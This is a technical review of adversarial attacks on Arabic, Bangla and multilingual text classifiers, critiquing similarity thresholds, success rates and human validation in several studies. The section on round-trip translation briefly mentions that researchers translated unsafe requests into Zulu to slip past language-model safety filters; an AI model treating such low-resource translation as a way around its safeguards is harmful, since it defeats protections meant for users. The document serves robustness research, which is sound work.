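The printed examples show what the filters and ratings missed. The hotel reviews have four labels: poor, fair, good and excellent. In one review, the attack replaced the opening word "Good" with "Excellent", and the classifier changed its label from good to excellent. The replacement is a plausible near-synonym and the sentence is fluent. But "Excellent" is also the name of the new label, so the new classification is at least as defensible as the old one.

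One dialect tweet read "May God have mercy on Nadine", a condolence, and went on to say how hard it must be. The attack changed "have mercy on" to "protect", which wishes a living person well, and the label changed from negative to positive. Alshahrani and colleagues gave the human raters only hotel reviews, whose standard Arabic is easier to assess for grammar, so the raters never judged this kind of case.

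## Bangla: a similarity threshold and what it lets through

In *destroR*, Ahmed and colleagues count an adversarial Bangla text as valid only if its LaBSE vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original's. LaBSE is a multilingual sentence encoder from Google that covers Bangla. The attack that swaps single words may also change at most 20% of a text's tokens. Evaluators in other languages could easily copy both rules, so it matters how much protection they give and whether they affected the published results.

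### Five classifiers, four data sets, five attacks

The classifiers label Bangla texts, mostly social media comments, as positive, negative or neutral. BanglaBERT is specific to Bangla, and BanglishBERT is its variant for mixed-language text. MuRIL and IndicBERTv2 cover Indian languages, and XLM-RoBERTa covers about 100 languages from around the world. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each of four data sets:

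| Data set | Source | Texts | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| youtube_sentiment | YouTube comments | 1,957 | negative (44%) |
| BASA_Cricket | Social media and newspaper articles | 2,085 | negative (73%) |
| CogniSenti | Social media | 4,599 | neutral (57%) |
| blp23 | Social media | 35,266 | negative (45%) |

They designed three attacks for Bangla:

- Paraphrase: a Bangla language model rewrites the whole text.
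- Back-translation: one model translates the text into English and another translates it back.
- Word swap: the attack ranks words by importance much as TextFooler does, hides one of them and lets XLM-RoBERTa fill the gap.

For comparison, the paper also tests two attacks from the English literature, TextFooler and BAE. BAE hides words and replaces them with predictions from a BERT language model.

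### How LaBSE learns to compare sentences

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, trained LaBSE on 17 billion single sentences and 6 billion translation pairs. Its 109 languages include Bengali, Arabic and Tibetan. In the main stage of training, the encoder receives a batch of $N$ sentences $x_i$ with their translations $y_i$. It learns to give each true pair a higher similarity score than any wrong pair in the batch. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of $x_i$ with $y_j$, training minimises the average over the batch of

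$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{\,s_{ij}-s_{ii}+m}\Bigr)$$

Training subtracts the margin $m$, normally 0.3, from the true pair's similarity score, so the encoder has to score the right translation clearly higher than the others. Two Bangla sentences with the same English translation both end up near that translation's vector, and therefore near each other, so an encoder trained on translations can also compare two sentences in one language.

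An encoder built for English has had no such training in Bangla, and its vocabulary may not cover the script. Even a multilingual vocabulary can have this problem. When Feng and colleagues tokenized Sinhala text with the vocabulary of an older multilingual BERT, 71% of the tokens came out as "unknown". They gave LaBSE a vocabulary roughly four times as large, with about 501,000 entries.

LaBSE is weaker at judging degrees of similarity. The wrong pairs in a batch mostly combine unrelated sentences, so the encoder is trained on few near misses, such as a sentence paired with the same sentence with "not" added. On a standard English test, LaBSE's scores correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.77 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.83 for its multilingual version. Feng and colleagues suspect that training on translations made LaBSE better at detecting equivalent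 meaning than at distinguishing degrees of overlap. An attack filter needs to distinguish degrees of overlap because an adversarial text usually overlaps heavily with its original.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means in Bangla

The closest large check on Bangla is *Samanantar* (Ramesh, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2021), which used LaBSE to find translations on the web and kept pairs that scored above 0.75 or 0.80, depending on the source. Bilingual speakers rated 957 English–Bengali pairs from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (the same meaning). Pairs more than 0.1 above the cut-off averaged 4.86, those up to 0.1 above it averaged 4.31, and those up to 0.1 below it, the range that includes 0.7, averaged 3.53. So a threshold of 0.7 accepts pairs that *Samanantar* discarded, and in which raters on average saw some difference in meaning.

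Their examples of errors show how large the difference can be. A Tamil sentence meaning "So, what are these containers?" scored 0.70 against the English "So, what are their strengths?" A Telugu sentence about reaching the quarter-finals scored 0.88 against an English one about the semifinals. Two Bangla sentences that share most of their words would probably score higher than these cross-language pairs.

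Ramesh and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.45 between LaBSE scores and human ratings for Bengali, the third highest of eleven Indian languages. All the sampled pairs scored fairly close to the cut-off, which tends to lower a correlation. LaBSE also tended to score shorter sentences higher (its correlation with length was −0.43), while the human ratings hardly depended on length (−0.16). Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that LaBSE can overestimate how well very short Bangla texts keep their meaning. Many of the comments they attacked are very short, and one is just "Salam, sir". Ramesh and colleagues had removed pairs with fewer than four English words, so their figures don't cover the shortest comments.

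Evidence from paraphrases is more favorable to LaBSE. In *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?*, Akter, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to paraphrase Bangla sentences that contained an idiom. Three native speakers rated 400 of the paraphrases from 0 (meaning lost) to 2 (faithful and natural). These ratings correlated at 0.72 with LaBSE's similarity between the paraphrase and a reference sentence, and at 0.15 with a simple measure of shared words.

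The correlation between LaBSE scores and human ratings almost disappears when we compare averages instead of individual sentences. Akter and colleagues tested each model with and without examples in the prompt, which gives sixteen averages, and the correlation across them is only about 0.07. GPT-OSS-20b had the highest LaBSE average, 0.88, but its human average was also 0.88, on a scale where 1 means "partially correct". Kimi-K2 without examples had the highest human average, 1.54, but a LaBSE average of 0.73. Part of the mismatch may be noise, because each human average covers only 25 paraphrases, but it is still a reason not to rank Bangla attacks by their average LaBSE score.

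Other researchers have chosen cut-offs for their own purposes. Feng and colleagues chose 0.6 after inspecting a sample, because pairs above it were likely to be full or partial translations. A partial translation can be useful for training a translation system, but in sentiment classification the missing part may be what expresses the sentiment. *Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings* (2021) used 0.75 and also checked its results at 0.65 and 0.85. The ranking of the systems stayed mostly the same, but their absolute scores fell at 0.85 and rose at 0.65. The paper's human check covered only pairs that people had judged to mean the same, so it measures how many good pairs each cut-off rejects but not how many bad ones it accepts.

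For an attack on a sentiment classifier, accepting bad pairs is a more serious error than rejecting good ones. A better way to set the threshold would be to have native speakers label the sentiment of each text in a set of Bangla pairs separately, then measure how many pairs with different labels pass at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

### Looking for the two limits in the results

Ahmed and colleagues state the LaBSE limit in their description of the attacker, but none of their four printed algorithms includes a similarity test. The paraphrase algorithm rewrites a text, queries the classifier and records a success if the label has changed, and the back-translation algorithm does the same with a translated text. The released code may contain a filter that the printed versions omit, but the paper doesn't report how many candidates such a filter rejected.

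The 20% limit is also missing from the word-swap algorithm, though it would seldom matter there. The algorithm hides one word at a time, so each adversarial text differs from its original by one word. That is at most 20% of any text with five or more words, so the limit would exclude only texts of four words or fewer. One of the printed successes should have been excluded, because it replaces "we" in a four-word Bangla sentence (roughly "We really are innocent Bengalis"), a change of 25%.

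The results don't include a perturbation rate or a similarity score for any attack. Each released record contains the original and adversarial texts, the predictions, the confidence scores, the number of queries and whether the attack succeeded. Anyone could calculate the missing measures from the two texts without running the attacks again.

The printed examples suggest that such a check is worthwhile. The researchers concede that one successful paraphrase altered the meaning. The original three-word comment means roughly "yeah, totally gone", and the paraphrase means roughly "completely all right". The classifier changed its answer from negative to positive, which is sensible for the new text, but the researchers count it as a successful attack.

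A back-translated example is harder to judge. It turns "in a word, extraordinary" into "It is unbelievable", and the classifier changes its label from positive to neutral. Ahmed and colleagues consider the meaning intact. But "unbelievable" can express praise or disbelief, and a reader who saw only the new text might not call it positive. The study did not have people validate either the meaning or the labels.

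The researchers support the quality of their paraphrases with published scores for the paraphrasing model, including a similarity of at least 0.91 on BERTScore. Those scores describe paraphrases in general, but successful attacks are only the paraphrases that change the classifier's label. Suppose that 95% of paraphrases keep the true sentiment and that the classifier correctly relabels the other 5%. If 15% of all paraphrases change the classifier's label, then a third of the apparent successes are invalid.

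### Success rates measured after adversarial training

The 54.2% success rate that the abstract gives for BAE is a residual rate, measured on models that the researchers had already hardened by adversarial training, which means adding adversarial texts to the training data. It can be mistaken for the rate against ordinary Bangla classifiers. The three versions of this training used paraphrases, back-translations, and the adversarial texts from all attack families. Each average covers sixty combinations of five models, four data sets and three kinds of training.

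| Models hardened with | Paraphrase | Back-translation | Word swap | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 16.4% | 22.9% | 0.2% | 33.5% | 56.2% |
| Back-translations | 15.4% | 20.9% | 0.4% | 32.0% | 54.8% |
| All attacks | 14.1% | 20.7% | 0.2% | 30.9% | 51.7% |
| Mean ASR | 15.3% | 21.5% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 54.2% |

Training on all the attacks gives the lowest rate in every column, though it ties with paraphrase training for the word swap. These rates allow a comparison between the three kinds of training, but they don't show how much any of them helped, because the matched test on undefended models was still unfinished. For example, the training would have made a large difference if BAE had succeeded against 80% of texts beforehand, but almost none if it had succeeded against 55%.

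Ahmed and colleagues also conclude that training on one attack lowers the success of others. Checking this, too, requires the attacks' success rate against undefended models. In the paraphrase column, models trained on paraphrases resisted the attack slightly less well than models trained on back-translations, which is a reason for caution about the conclusion.

### The word-swap attack in two settings

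Before this benchmark, the researchers had tested their own three attacks on a single BanglaBERT classifier that had not been adversarially trained. They fine-tuned it on blp23 and attacked it with texts from blp23 and the YouTube collection. Its F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 100% before the attacks, so they evidently left out texts that the classifier already misclassified.

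| Attack | Undefended BanglaBERT, YouTube texts | Undefended BanglaBERT, blp23 texts | Hardened BanglaBERT, four data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 12.8% | 13.4% | 16.3% |
| Back-translation | 17.8% | 13.9% | 23.4% |
| Word swap | 25.6% | 30.5% | 0.0% |

The word swap was the strongest of the three attacks in the first setting but had no measurable effect in the second. Adversarial training alone is unlikely to explain this fall from about 30% to zero. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the word swap's replacements rarely change the label once a model has seen Bangla adversarial texts in training. But BAE also takes its replacements from a language model, and it still succeeded against 58.6% of texts on hardened BanglaBERT. BAE has the advantage of being able to replace several words, but the word swap was limited to one word in both settings.

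Several other things differ between the two settings:

- The first test used one classifier, fine-tuned on one data set. The benchmark fine-tuned models on four data sets, with different text lengths and label frequencies.
- The benchmark may have enforced the LaBSE and 20% limits more strictly than the earlier test.
- The first test was small, with 160 YouTube texts and 190 from blp23 for this attack. The algorithm can also stop once it has reached a preset number of successes.
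- The two tests may have counted different things. The algorithm saves up to ten results for each original, so the 160 and 190 may be results instead of originals.

Both totals are multiples of ten, which would fit 16 and 19 originals with ten results each. In that case, the 25.6% is 41 successful results from as few as 16 originals, at least five of which (31%) had a success. The usual margin of error, about seven points either way, assumes 160 independent texts and would be far too narrow.

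The paraphrase and back-translation attacks, by contrast, succeeded more often against hardened BanglaBERT. Because the data also changed, this doesn't show that adversarial training weakened the model, but it does mean the first test can't substitute for the missing undefended results. A valid comparison would run the same attack code on the same texts, against the same models with and without hardening.

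### MuRIL and the Bangla-specific models

The researchers also averaged the attack success rates for each model. BAE's average was lowest against MuRIL, at 40.2%, followed by XLM-RoBERTa (50.5%), IndicBERTv2 (57.7%), BanglaBERT (58.6%) and BanglishBERT (64.2%). MuRIL was also the hardest to fool with TextFooler, paraphrases and back-translations. Pretraining specifically on Bangla therefore did not make these models more robust.

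These results all come from one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Fine-tuning the same model with another seed can produce a classifier with different weaknesses. Each figure averages twelve hardened versions of a model, which reduces some of the noise, but the rest can't be measured without repeated runs. The 24-point gap between MuRIL and BanglishBERT may well appear again with another seed, but the 0.9-point gap between IndicBERTv2 and BanglaBERT is too small to interpret, particularly since the order is reversed for paraphrases.

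These rates are hard to interpret without each model's accuracy. A classifier that labelled everything "negative" would be right on 73% of BASA_Cricket, and no attack could change its output, so its ASR would be 0%. MuRIL may not behave this way, but a model that strongly favours the most common label will look more robust than it is. Ahmed and colleagues attribute MuRIL's robustness to its broader vocabulary of word pieces and propose to investigate this in future work.

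### Do the gentler attacks trade strength for quality?

BAE and TextFooler succeed more often than the paraphrase and back-translation attacks. Ahmed and colleagues interpret the difference as a trade-off in which the English attacks aim only to flip the label, while their own accept a lower success rate to preserve meaning. But TextFooler was also designed to preserve meaning, using a sentence-similarity filter, as their own comparison of methods notes. More importantly, they compared the success rates of all five attacks but not the quality of the texts on a common score, so the paraphrases could be better than BAE's texts, equally good or worse.

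The attacks also differ in how hard they search. TextFooler tries many replacements and queries the classifier about each. The printed paraphrase algorithm produces one paraphrase, and if the label doesn't change, it moves on to the next text. If each new paraphrase had an independent 15.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ paraphrases succeeds would be

$$1-(1-0.153)^k$$

For five paraphrases this is 56%, slightly above BAE's rate. The real gain would be smaller because paraphrases of the same text resemble one another. But Ahmed and colleagues expect that generating several paraphrases and choosing the best would raise the success rate "without sacrificing fidelity". If they are right, at least part of the gap comes from the amount of searching rather than from a trade-off with quality.

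A fair test would give every attack the same number of queries and the same LaBSE threshold, and have native speakers label a sample of each attack's successes. If the paraphrases had a lower success rate but kept their label more often, that would be evidence of a trade-off.

### Classifier confidence and the word "perplexity"

Ahmed and colleagues treat a large loss of confidence as a partial success, even when the label stays the same. For failed attacks they report

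$$\delta = 100\times(\text{confidence before}-\text{confidence after})$$

In one example, paraphrasing a headline about Putin's party heading for a big win in Russia lowered the classifier's confidence from 0.89 to 0.37, close to the one in three expected from guessing among three labels, but the classifier still called the headline positive. Paraphrasing "My country is Bangladesh. I am proud" instead raised confidence from 0.38 to 0.88. Across all failed attacks on the single BanglaBERT classifier, mean confidence fell only from 77.3% to 74.7%, so changes as large as these are not typical.

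This measure can detect effects too small to change a label, which is useful for comparing weak attacks on small samples. It should stay separate from ASR because the classifier's answer is still correct. A fall in confidence may even be appropriate if the new text is ambiguous, and in the bachelor's thesis version of the project, Ahmed and colleagues described their aim as producing "ambiguous inputs".

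The classifier's starting confidence also matters when judging successful attacks. For the four-word sentence about innocent Bengalis, its confidence in "neutral" was only 0.37 before the attack. The classifier was already close to guessing, so changing its answer is weaker evidence of a flaw than a flip from 0.90 would be.

The researchers call this low confidence "model perplexity", which is unrelated to perplexity as a measure of fluency. For example, adding a full stop to "Salam, sir" lowered the classifier's confidence from 0.82 to 0.64, but the greeting reads as naturally as before.

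## TextFooler in seventy languages: what remains when the quality filters are missing

The Tibetan, Arabic and Bangla attacks were each designed for one language. Lent ran a single version of TextFooler in seventy languages, after removing or replacing every part that relies on tools most of them lack. Because the attack follows the same rules in every language, its success rates are easier to compare than those of separate studies. But the rules are much looser than TextFooler's original ones, and speakers checked only 80 of the altered texts.

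### Languages, texts and classifiers

By the 2020 classification that Lent uses, 29 of the languages are low-resource (classes 1 and 2), 33 are medium-resource (classes 3 and 4) and eight are high-resource (class 5). Some of the seventy are variants of the same language. Simplified and traditional Chinese count separately, and so do "Norwegian" and "Norwegian Bokmål", although both Norwegian entries use the same texts in Bokmål, the more common of Norwegian's two written standards.

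The classifiers assign topics to texts. Taxi1500 consists of Bible verses sorted into six topics, and SIB200 consists of sentences from Wikimedia's news, children's and travel sites sorted into seven. Each dataset has the same texts in every language, so one language can't look weaker just because its texts cover harder subjects. The English texts average 28 words in Taxi1500 and 21 in SIB200.

Lent fine-tuned eight pretrained models. Four are Goldfish models, which are small and trained on 5 MB, 10 MB, 100 MB or 1 GB of text in a single language. The other four are mBERT, two sizes of XLM-R (called XLM-RoBERTa in the Bangla study) and Glot500, which covers 511 languages. Fine-tuning all eight on two data sets with three random seeds in seventy languages would give 3,360 classifiers. Some languages have too little text for the larger Goldfish models, so the actual total is lower, though still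 above 3,000.

With 134 attacked texts, the average per model and language, a success rate of 39% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The more accurate models had more texts to attack. Judging by its accuracies in low-resource languages, XLM-R large had about 157 texts per language on Taxi1500 and 267 on SIB200. Averaging over languages reduces the noise further, but less than the number of classifiers suggests, because each dataset has the same sentences in every language. If those sentences are unusually easy to attack, they may be so in many languages.

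### What the attack loses

| Part of TextFooler | Multilingual version | Likely effect on ASR | Likely effect on the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-word lists | Dropped | Slight rise | Damaged function words |
| Word vectors tuned to synonyms | General word vectors from fastText | Up or down | Misspellings, wrong word forms, antonyms |
| Part-of-speech check | Dropped | Rise | Words that don't fit the grammar |
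| Sentence encoder | Dropped | Rise of a few points | More unrelated words |

Losing the stop-word list probably raises ASR only slightly, since a word like "the" carries little information about a text's topic, so the importance ranking should put it near the bottom. Evaluators could approximate the list in any language that has some raw text by taking the most frequent words, which are mostly function words.

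The source of synonyms deserves more attention. Removing the limit on word similarity from Morris and colleagues' strict English version raised the success rate by 42 to 73 points across five data sets, while removing the sentence encoder check raised it by 18 to 31 points.

Lent keeps a limit on word similarity but measures it with fastText vectors, which are available for 157 languages. The original vectors push antonyms apart. FastText derives its vectors from the contexts words occur in and the letter sequences inside them, so a word's nearest neighbours can include its opposite, its other inflected forms and its misspellings. Because synonyms are harder to find this way, Lent lowers the minimum cosine from the 0.7 in the TextFooler paper to 0.6. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, because cosines from different sets of vectors are on different scales. Even within fastText,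 0.6 may be stricter in one language than in another.

This change can lower or raise ASR. If few neighbours of a word reach 0.6, the attack runs out of candidates and fails, even if the classifier is weak. If many of the neighbours are misspellings, the classifier has to handle letter sequences it has rarely seen, and the attack may succeed without finding any synonyms.

The multilingual version seems to skip the part-of-speech check in every language, even the 45 that have a tagger. This makes the texts in those 45 languages worse than necessary, but it also keeps the attack from being stricter in English than in Telugu.

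Removing the sentence encoder also raises ASR. When Jin and colleagues stopped using it as a filter, the success rate calculated from BERT's accuracies rose from 86.6% to 92.8% on film-review sentences, which are about as long as those in SIB200, and from 85.0% to 87.7% on full reviews. Lent's version has no encoder to pick the closest of several successful candidates, so it keeps the first one that flips the label, even if a later one would have read better.

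LaBSE, the encoder used in the Bangla study, could have filtered the texts in at least some of the seventy languages. But using it only in those languages would have weakened the attack there, and success rates would no longer have been comparable across languages.

The study doesn't measure how much each missing filter contributes to ASR. English would be a good place to test this, because all the tools exist for it. Running the original and the multilingual version against the same English classifiers would show how many points of ASR come from the looser rules.

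The perturbation rate averages 0.14, or about one word in seven, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Lent considers this similar to the original TextFooler, which changed 16.7% of the words in film-review sentences when attacking BERT. But the rate counts a misspelling the same as a good synonym, so it doesn't show that the two versions produce texts of similar quality.

### Success rates by resource group

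Lent's main results cover the 45 languages that all eight models had seen in pretraining. These are the averages for XLM-R large, the biggest of the eight:

| XLM-R large | Low-resource (8) | Medium-resource (30) | High-resource (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIB200, test accuracy | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| SIB200, ASR of TextFooler | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SIB200, ASR of round-trip translation | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
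| Taxi1500, test accuracy | 71% | 70% | 71% |
| Taxi1500, ASR of TextFooler | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Taxi1500, ASR of round-trip translation | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

On SIB200, TextFooler succeeds more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones against all eight models. On Taxi1500, it succeeds most often in medium-resource languages, also against all eight. Its Taxi1500 success rate against XLM-R large is the same in low- and high-resource languages, and against five of the other seven models it is lower in low-resource languages. Taxi1500 therefore doesn't support the conclusion, suggested by SIB200, that languages with fewer resources are easier to attack.

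The 13-point gap on SIB200 is also imprecise. Success rates vary within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for the low-resource languages and 0.11 for the high-resource ones. Treating the languages as independent samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 24 points for the gap. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but it could be quite small.

The low-resource group is also less varied than its label suggests. The eight entries are Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Telugu, Kyrgyz and Norwegian, which appears twice. For XLM-R, the two Norwegian entries use the same model and texts, so the average counts Norwegian twice. Every language in the group had the gigabyte of text needed to train the largest Goldfish model. Languages with less text, such as Haitian Creole, Yoruba and Uyghur, are missing.

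Lent reports a second set of averages over all languages each model had seen. For XLM-R large on SIB200, ASR in the low-resource group rises to 0.53, while the medium- and high-resource groups stay at 0.35 and 0.24. The extra languages are harder for the classifier, whose accuracy in the low-resource group falls from 88% to 79%.

Some of them may be languages that XLM-R was not pretrained on. According to the study's coverage lists, XLM-R covers 30 of the 33 medium-resource languages, the same 30 as in the main results. The two medium-resource averages should therefore be identical, but they are 0.34 and 0.35, and their standard deviations differ more clearly (0.05 and 0.08). Either the coverage list is wrong or unseen languages were included in the second calculation. If the low-resource average of 0.53 also includes unseen languages, it partly measures how a model performs on languages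 absent from its pretraining.

### Where a gap between languages can come from

A higher ASR may mean that the classifier is weaker in that language. Jin and colleagues found that more accurate models are generally harder to attack, and the two data sets fit this pattern, since accuracy is higher and ASR is lower on SIB200. When accuracy is low, more of the correct answers are partly due to luck, and these are easy to overturn. The smallest Goldfish models label only 35% of low-resource SIB200 test texts correctly, and guessing in proportion to the label frequencies would get 17% right. This helps explain their ASR of 0.84.

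But accuracy doesn't explain the gap for XLM-R large, whose accuracy is almost the same in all three groups. The amount of pretraining text doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. The largest Goldfish models were pretrained on a gigabyte of text for each language, yet TextFooler's ASR on SIB200 is 0.50 for the low-resource group and 0.34 for the high-resource group. That 16-point gap is at least as large as XLM-R large's. The quality of the pretraining text may still vary, and the languages may differ in ways that affect the attack.

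It can even be unclear whether a model has been trained on a language. Lent also tested CINO, the multilingual model from the Tibetan studies, on Kazakh. CINO was trained on Kazakh in the Arabic script, but both data sets use Cyrillic. It did poorly, as expected with a different alphabet, so the result isn't evidence about multilingual models in general.

The quality of the synonym source probably varies with the amount of text used to build it. Lent reports one perturbation rate for the whole study, so readers can't check this from the published averages. Figures for each language would help, particularly the number of candidates per word and the share of texts on which the attack ran out of them. If ASR is low, few candidates would point to a weak attacker and many to a robust classifier.

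Word structure affects both the perturbation rate and how much damage a replacement does. In Kannada, Malayalam and Telugu, where endings carry much of the grammar, fastText may offer the right word with the wrong ending, which can confuse the classifier and makes the sentence ungrammatical. One of Lent's printed examples shows the same problem in Danish, with a synonym that has the wrong inflection.

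A longer text gives the attack more words to try, but each word usually matters less to the classifier's answer. The texts are translations of one another, so differences in word count between languages come mostly from how each language builds words. This makes the effects of length and word structure hard to separate.

Domain could explain why the two data sets disagree. The Bible is a large part of the available text for some low-resource languages, so a model may handle biblical wording better than news or travel writing. Lent did not check whether the test texts were in the pretraining data and considers some overlap likely. Better handling of biblical text would lower ASR on Taxi1500 in those languages, but the study does not test this.

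### Round-trip translation as a baseline

Lent's second attack translates each text into Zulu and back with NLLB, a translation model that covers all seventy languages. The idea comes from researchers who translated unsafe requests into languages such as Zulu to get past the safety filters of large language models. Lent chose Zulu partly because it is not closely related to any of the seventy languages.

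Round-trip translation is a useful baseline because it produces one new version of each text without using the classifier's output. TextFooler can try up to 50 replacements for every word, or more than a thousand in a text of 21 words, and checks the classifier's probabilities as it goes. On XLM-R large, TextFooler succeeds between two and just over three times as often as round-trip translation. The baseline roughly estimates how many labels would change under any clumsy rewriting, and TextFooler's additional successes come from its search and the kind of changes it makes.

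Lent concludes that studies relying on machine translation may underestimate the threat from targeted attacks. That seems right for these classifiers. Translated text also tends to be simpler than text originally written in the language, which may make it easier to classify. But the comparison doesn't control for quality, because no speaker rated the round-trip translations. If a translation drops the words that indicate the topic, the classifier's new label may be correct. A stronger baseline would translate each text through several languages and count a success if any version flipped the label. This would give it several attempts, as the attack has.

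The baseline's results also suggest that the SIB200 gap depends on the attack and the model as well as the languages. On XLM-R large, the baseline succeeds most often in medium-resource languages on both data sets. On mBERT, its ASR on SIB200 falls from 0.34 in low-resource languages to 0.23 in medium-resource and 0.14 in high-resource languages, a steeper decline than TextFooler's 0.57, 0.50 and 0.45.

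Translation can also undo an attack. *Lost In Translation* (2023) ran six English attacks on film reviews and translated the adversarial texts into Spanish, German or French and back. On average, over 66% of them no longer fooled the classifier after translation through at least one of the three languages. This happened most often with TextFooler's texts. An ASR measured on the raw text may therefore overstate the risk for a system that translates its input before classifying it. However, translation between English and Spanish is probably much better than for many of Lent's languages.

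### What the speakers found

To see how much quality was lost without the filters, Lent asked one native or highly proficient speaker of each of eight languages to judge ten randomly chosen pairs of original and adversarial texts. The languages were English, simplified Chinese, Hindi, Hungarian, Bengali, Danish, Haitian Creole and Norwegian. All the judges worked in natural language processing. The pairs all came from SIB200. Lent left out the Bible verses because their style is archaic and they aren't equally relevant to every culture.

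| Judgement | Texts out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and grammatical | 29 | 36.25% |
| Grammatical but awkward | 25 | 31.25% |
| Ungrammatical but mostly natural | 13 | 16.25% |
| Awkward and ungrammatical | 13 | 16.25% |
| Original label kept | 75 | 93.75% |

In the first two rows combined, 54 texts, or 67.5%, were grammatical. The judges also classified the changes, finding synonyms in 29 texts, typos in 20, both in five and something else in 26. This last group included wrong case or verb endings, other forms of the same word, antonyms and noise. The instructions defined "synonym" as any word used in a similar context, so even those 29 texts may contain replacements with a different meaning.

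The attacks preserved labels much better than they preserved fluency. A topic usually depends on several words, so a bad replacement that would reverse a sentiment can leave the topic unchanged. In one of the exceptions, "people" was changed to "tourists" in a science text, which could then also have been labelled travel.

The wording of the label question makes the 93.75% harder to interpret. Judges saw the original text and its true label, and decided whether the changes could lead a "reasonably-trained classifier" away from that label, rather than saying what the text was about. Seeing the true label makes it easier to agree with it, which inflates the share of preserved labels. But a judge might also expect heavy noise to confuse a classifier even if the topic remained obvious to people, which would lower the share.

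Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, avoided both problems by showing people one text at a time and asking for its sentiment. Their 378 participants gave the expected label to 85.9% of TextFooler's English texts and 88.8% of the originals, a difference that chance could explain. As in *LimeAttack*, most of the disagreement with the expected labels also occurred on unaltered text. Across nine attacks, participants gave the expected label to 71.9% of the altered texts, and for two of those attacks to only 55.4%.

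Lent's fluency figures have no such baseline because the judges did not rate the original sentences. Some of the translated sentences in SIB200 may already sound awkward. People also introduce errors when they choose replacement words. According to *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human substitutions increased the number of grammatical errors in 34.7% of English reviews, compared with 56.5% for TextFooler. If speakers found only 80% of SIB200's originals fluent and grammatical, the attack would have lowered that share from 80% to 36%, rather than from 100%.

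### How much 80 texts can show

A confidence interval shows how far a small sample might be from the true share. The simplest version adds and subtracts a margin around the observed share, but it works badly when that share is near 0% or 100%. If all ten texts in one language kept their label, its margin would be zero, as if ten texts had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share $p$ among $n$ texts, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

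$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval is about 86% to 97% for the share of texts that kept their label (75 of 80) and about 27% to 47% for the share that were both fluent and grammatical (29 of 80). For a language in which all ten texts kept their label, the interval is 72% to 100%, so ten texts are too few to rule out that the attack changes the true label in a quarter of cases.

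These intervals are valid only if the 80 judgements are independent, but each judge made ten, and some people are stricter than others. If one person's judgements had a correlation of 0.1, the 80 would carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval for fluent and grammatical texts would widen to roughly 23% to 51%. Because each language had only one judge, it is impossible to tell whether a low score reflects poor texts or a strict judge.

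Only two of the eight languages checked, Haitian Creole and Norwegian, are low-resource by Lent's classification, so 20 texts represent 29 languages. The average of 0.39 in the main results excludes Haitian Creole because XLM-R had not seen it. Of the low-resource languages in that average, the check covers only Norwegian, with ten texts. It doesn't cover Kyrgyz or any of the Indian languages in that group.

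### From ASR to a valid success rate

Multiplying ASR by the share of successful texts that pass a quality check gives a valid success rate. Requiring texts to be both fluent and grammatical, the calculation for XLM-R large on low-resource SIB200 texts is

$$0.39\times 0.3625\approx 0.14$$

The classifier would then fail on about one text in seven instead of two in five. The two ends of the Wilson interval give failure rates of 0.10 and 0.18, a range that does not account for any error in the 0.39.

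The rate depends heavily on which check is used. It is 0.37 if every text that keeps its label counts, and 0.26 if every grammatical text counts. A strict definition would require a text to be fluent, be grammatical and keep its label. Lent doesn't publish how many texts passed all three checks, but at most five of the 29 fluent and grammatical texts can have lost their label. Between 24 and 29 therefore passed, so the strict rate is between 0.12 and 0.14.

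All of these products are illustrations, not measured rates for any language. They multiply one model's ASR in one set of languages by a quality share pooled over a different set of eight. They also assume that the judges saw only successful attacks, and that texts that fooled XLM-R large were as good as those that fooled other models.

Multiplying the success rates of all three groups by 0.3625 and comparing them would be especially risky. Using the same factor for every group keeps the ranking the same, although quality may well be lower where the word vectors are poorer. If 25% of successful texts were fluent and grammatical in low-resource languages and 50% in high-resource ones, the valid success rates on SIB200 would be about 0.10 and 0.13, and the high-resource languages would now look more vulnerable.

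### Imperfect texts as a diagnosis

Lent acknowledges the loss of quality but argues that the texts still help diagnose weak models. Many of these languages have no spelling or grammar checker, so a clumsy text that an English system might reject would reach the classifier. Lent considers the texts less useful for high-resource languages.

This is convincing as a claim about the classifier's mistakes. People write awkward sentences and make typos, and a topic classifier should recognise a sports report despite a wrong verb ending. If an adversarial text keeps its topic, the wrong label is an error however the text reads. The 93.75% therefore supports the diagnosis better than the fluency figures do, though the doubts about how Lent asked the question still apply.

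It is less certain that the texts would work as a covert attack. Without a grammar checker, there is one less automatic check to pass, but a speaker of the language may still notice that something is wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that altered texts pose little threat if readers recognise them as altered, and their participants identified 60.3% of English adversarial texts as computer-altered. This objection matters for phishing or fake news, which have to convince readers, but less for material such as pirated documents, whose readers don't mind signs of tampering.

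Some of the noise would also be easy to catch without a grammar checker. In one printed Haitian Creole example, the attack changed tokens that aren't words. A rule against changing numbers and symbols takes a few lines of code in any language and would make the remaining successes more informative.

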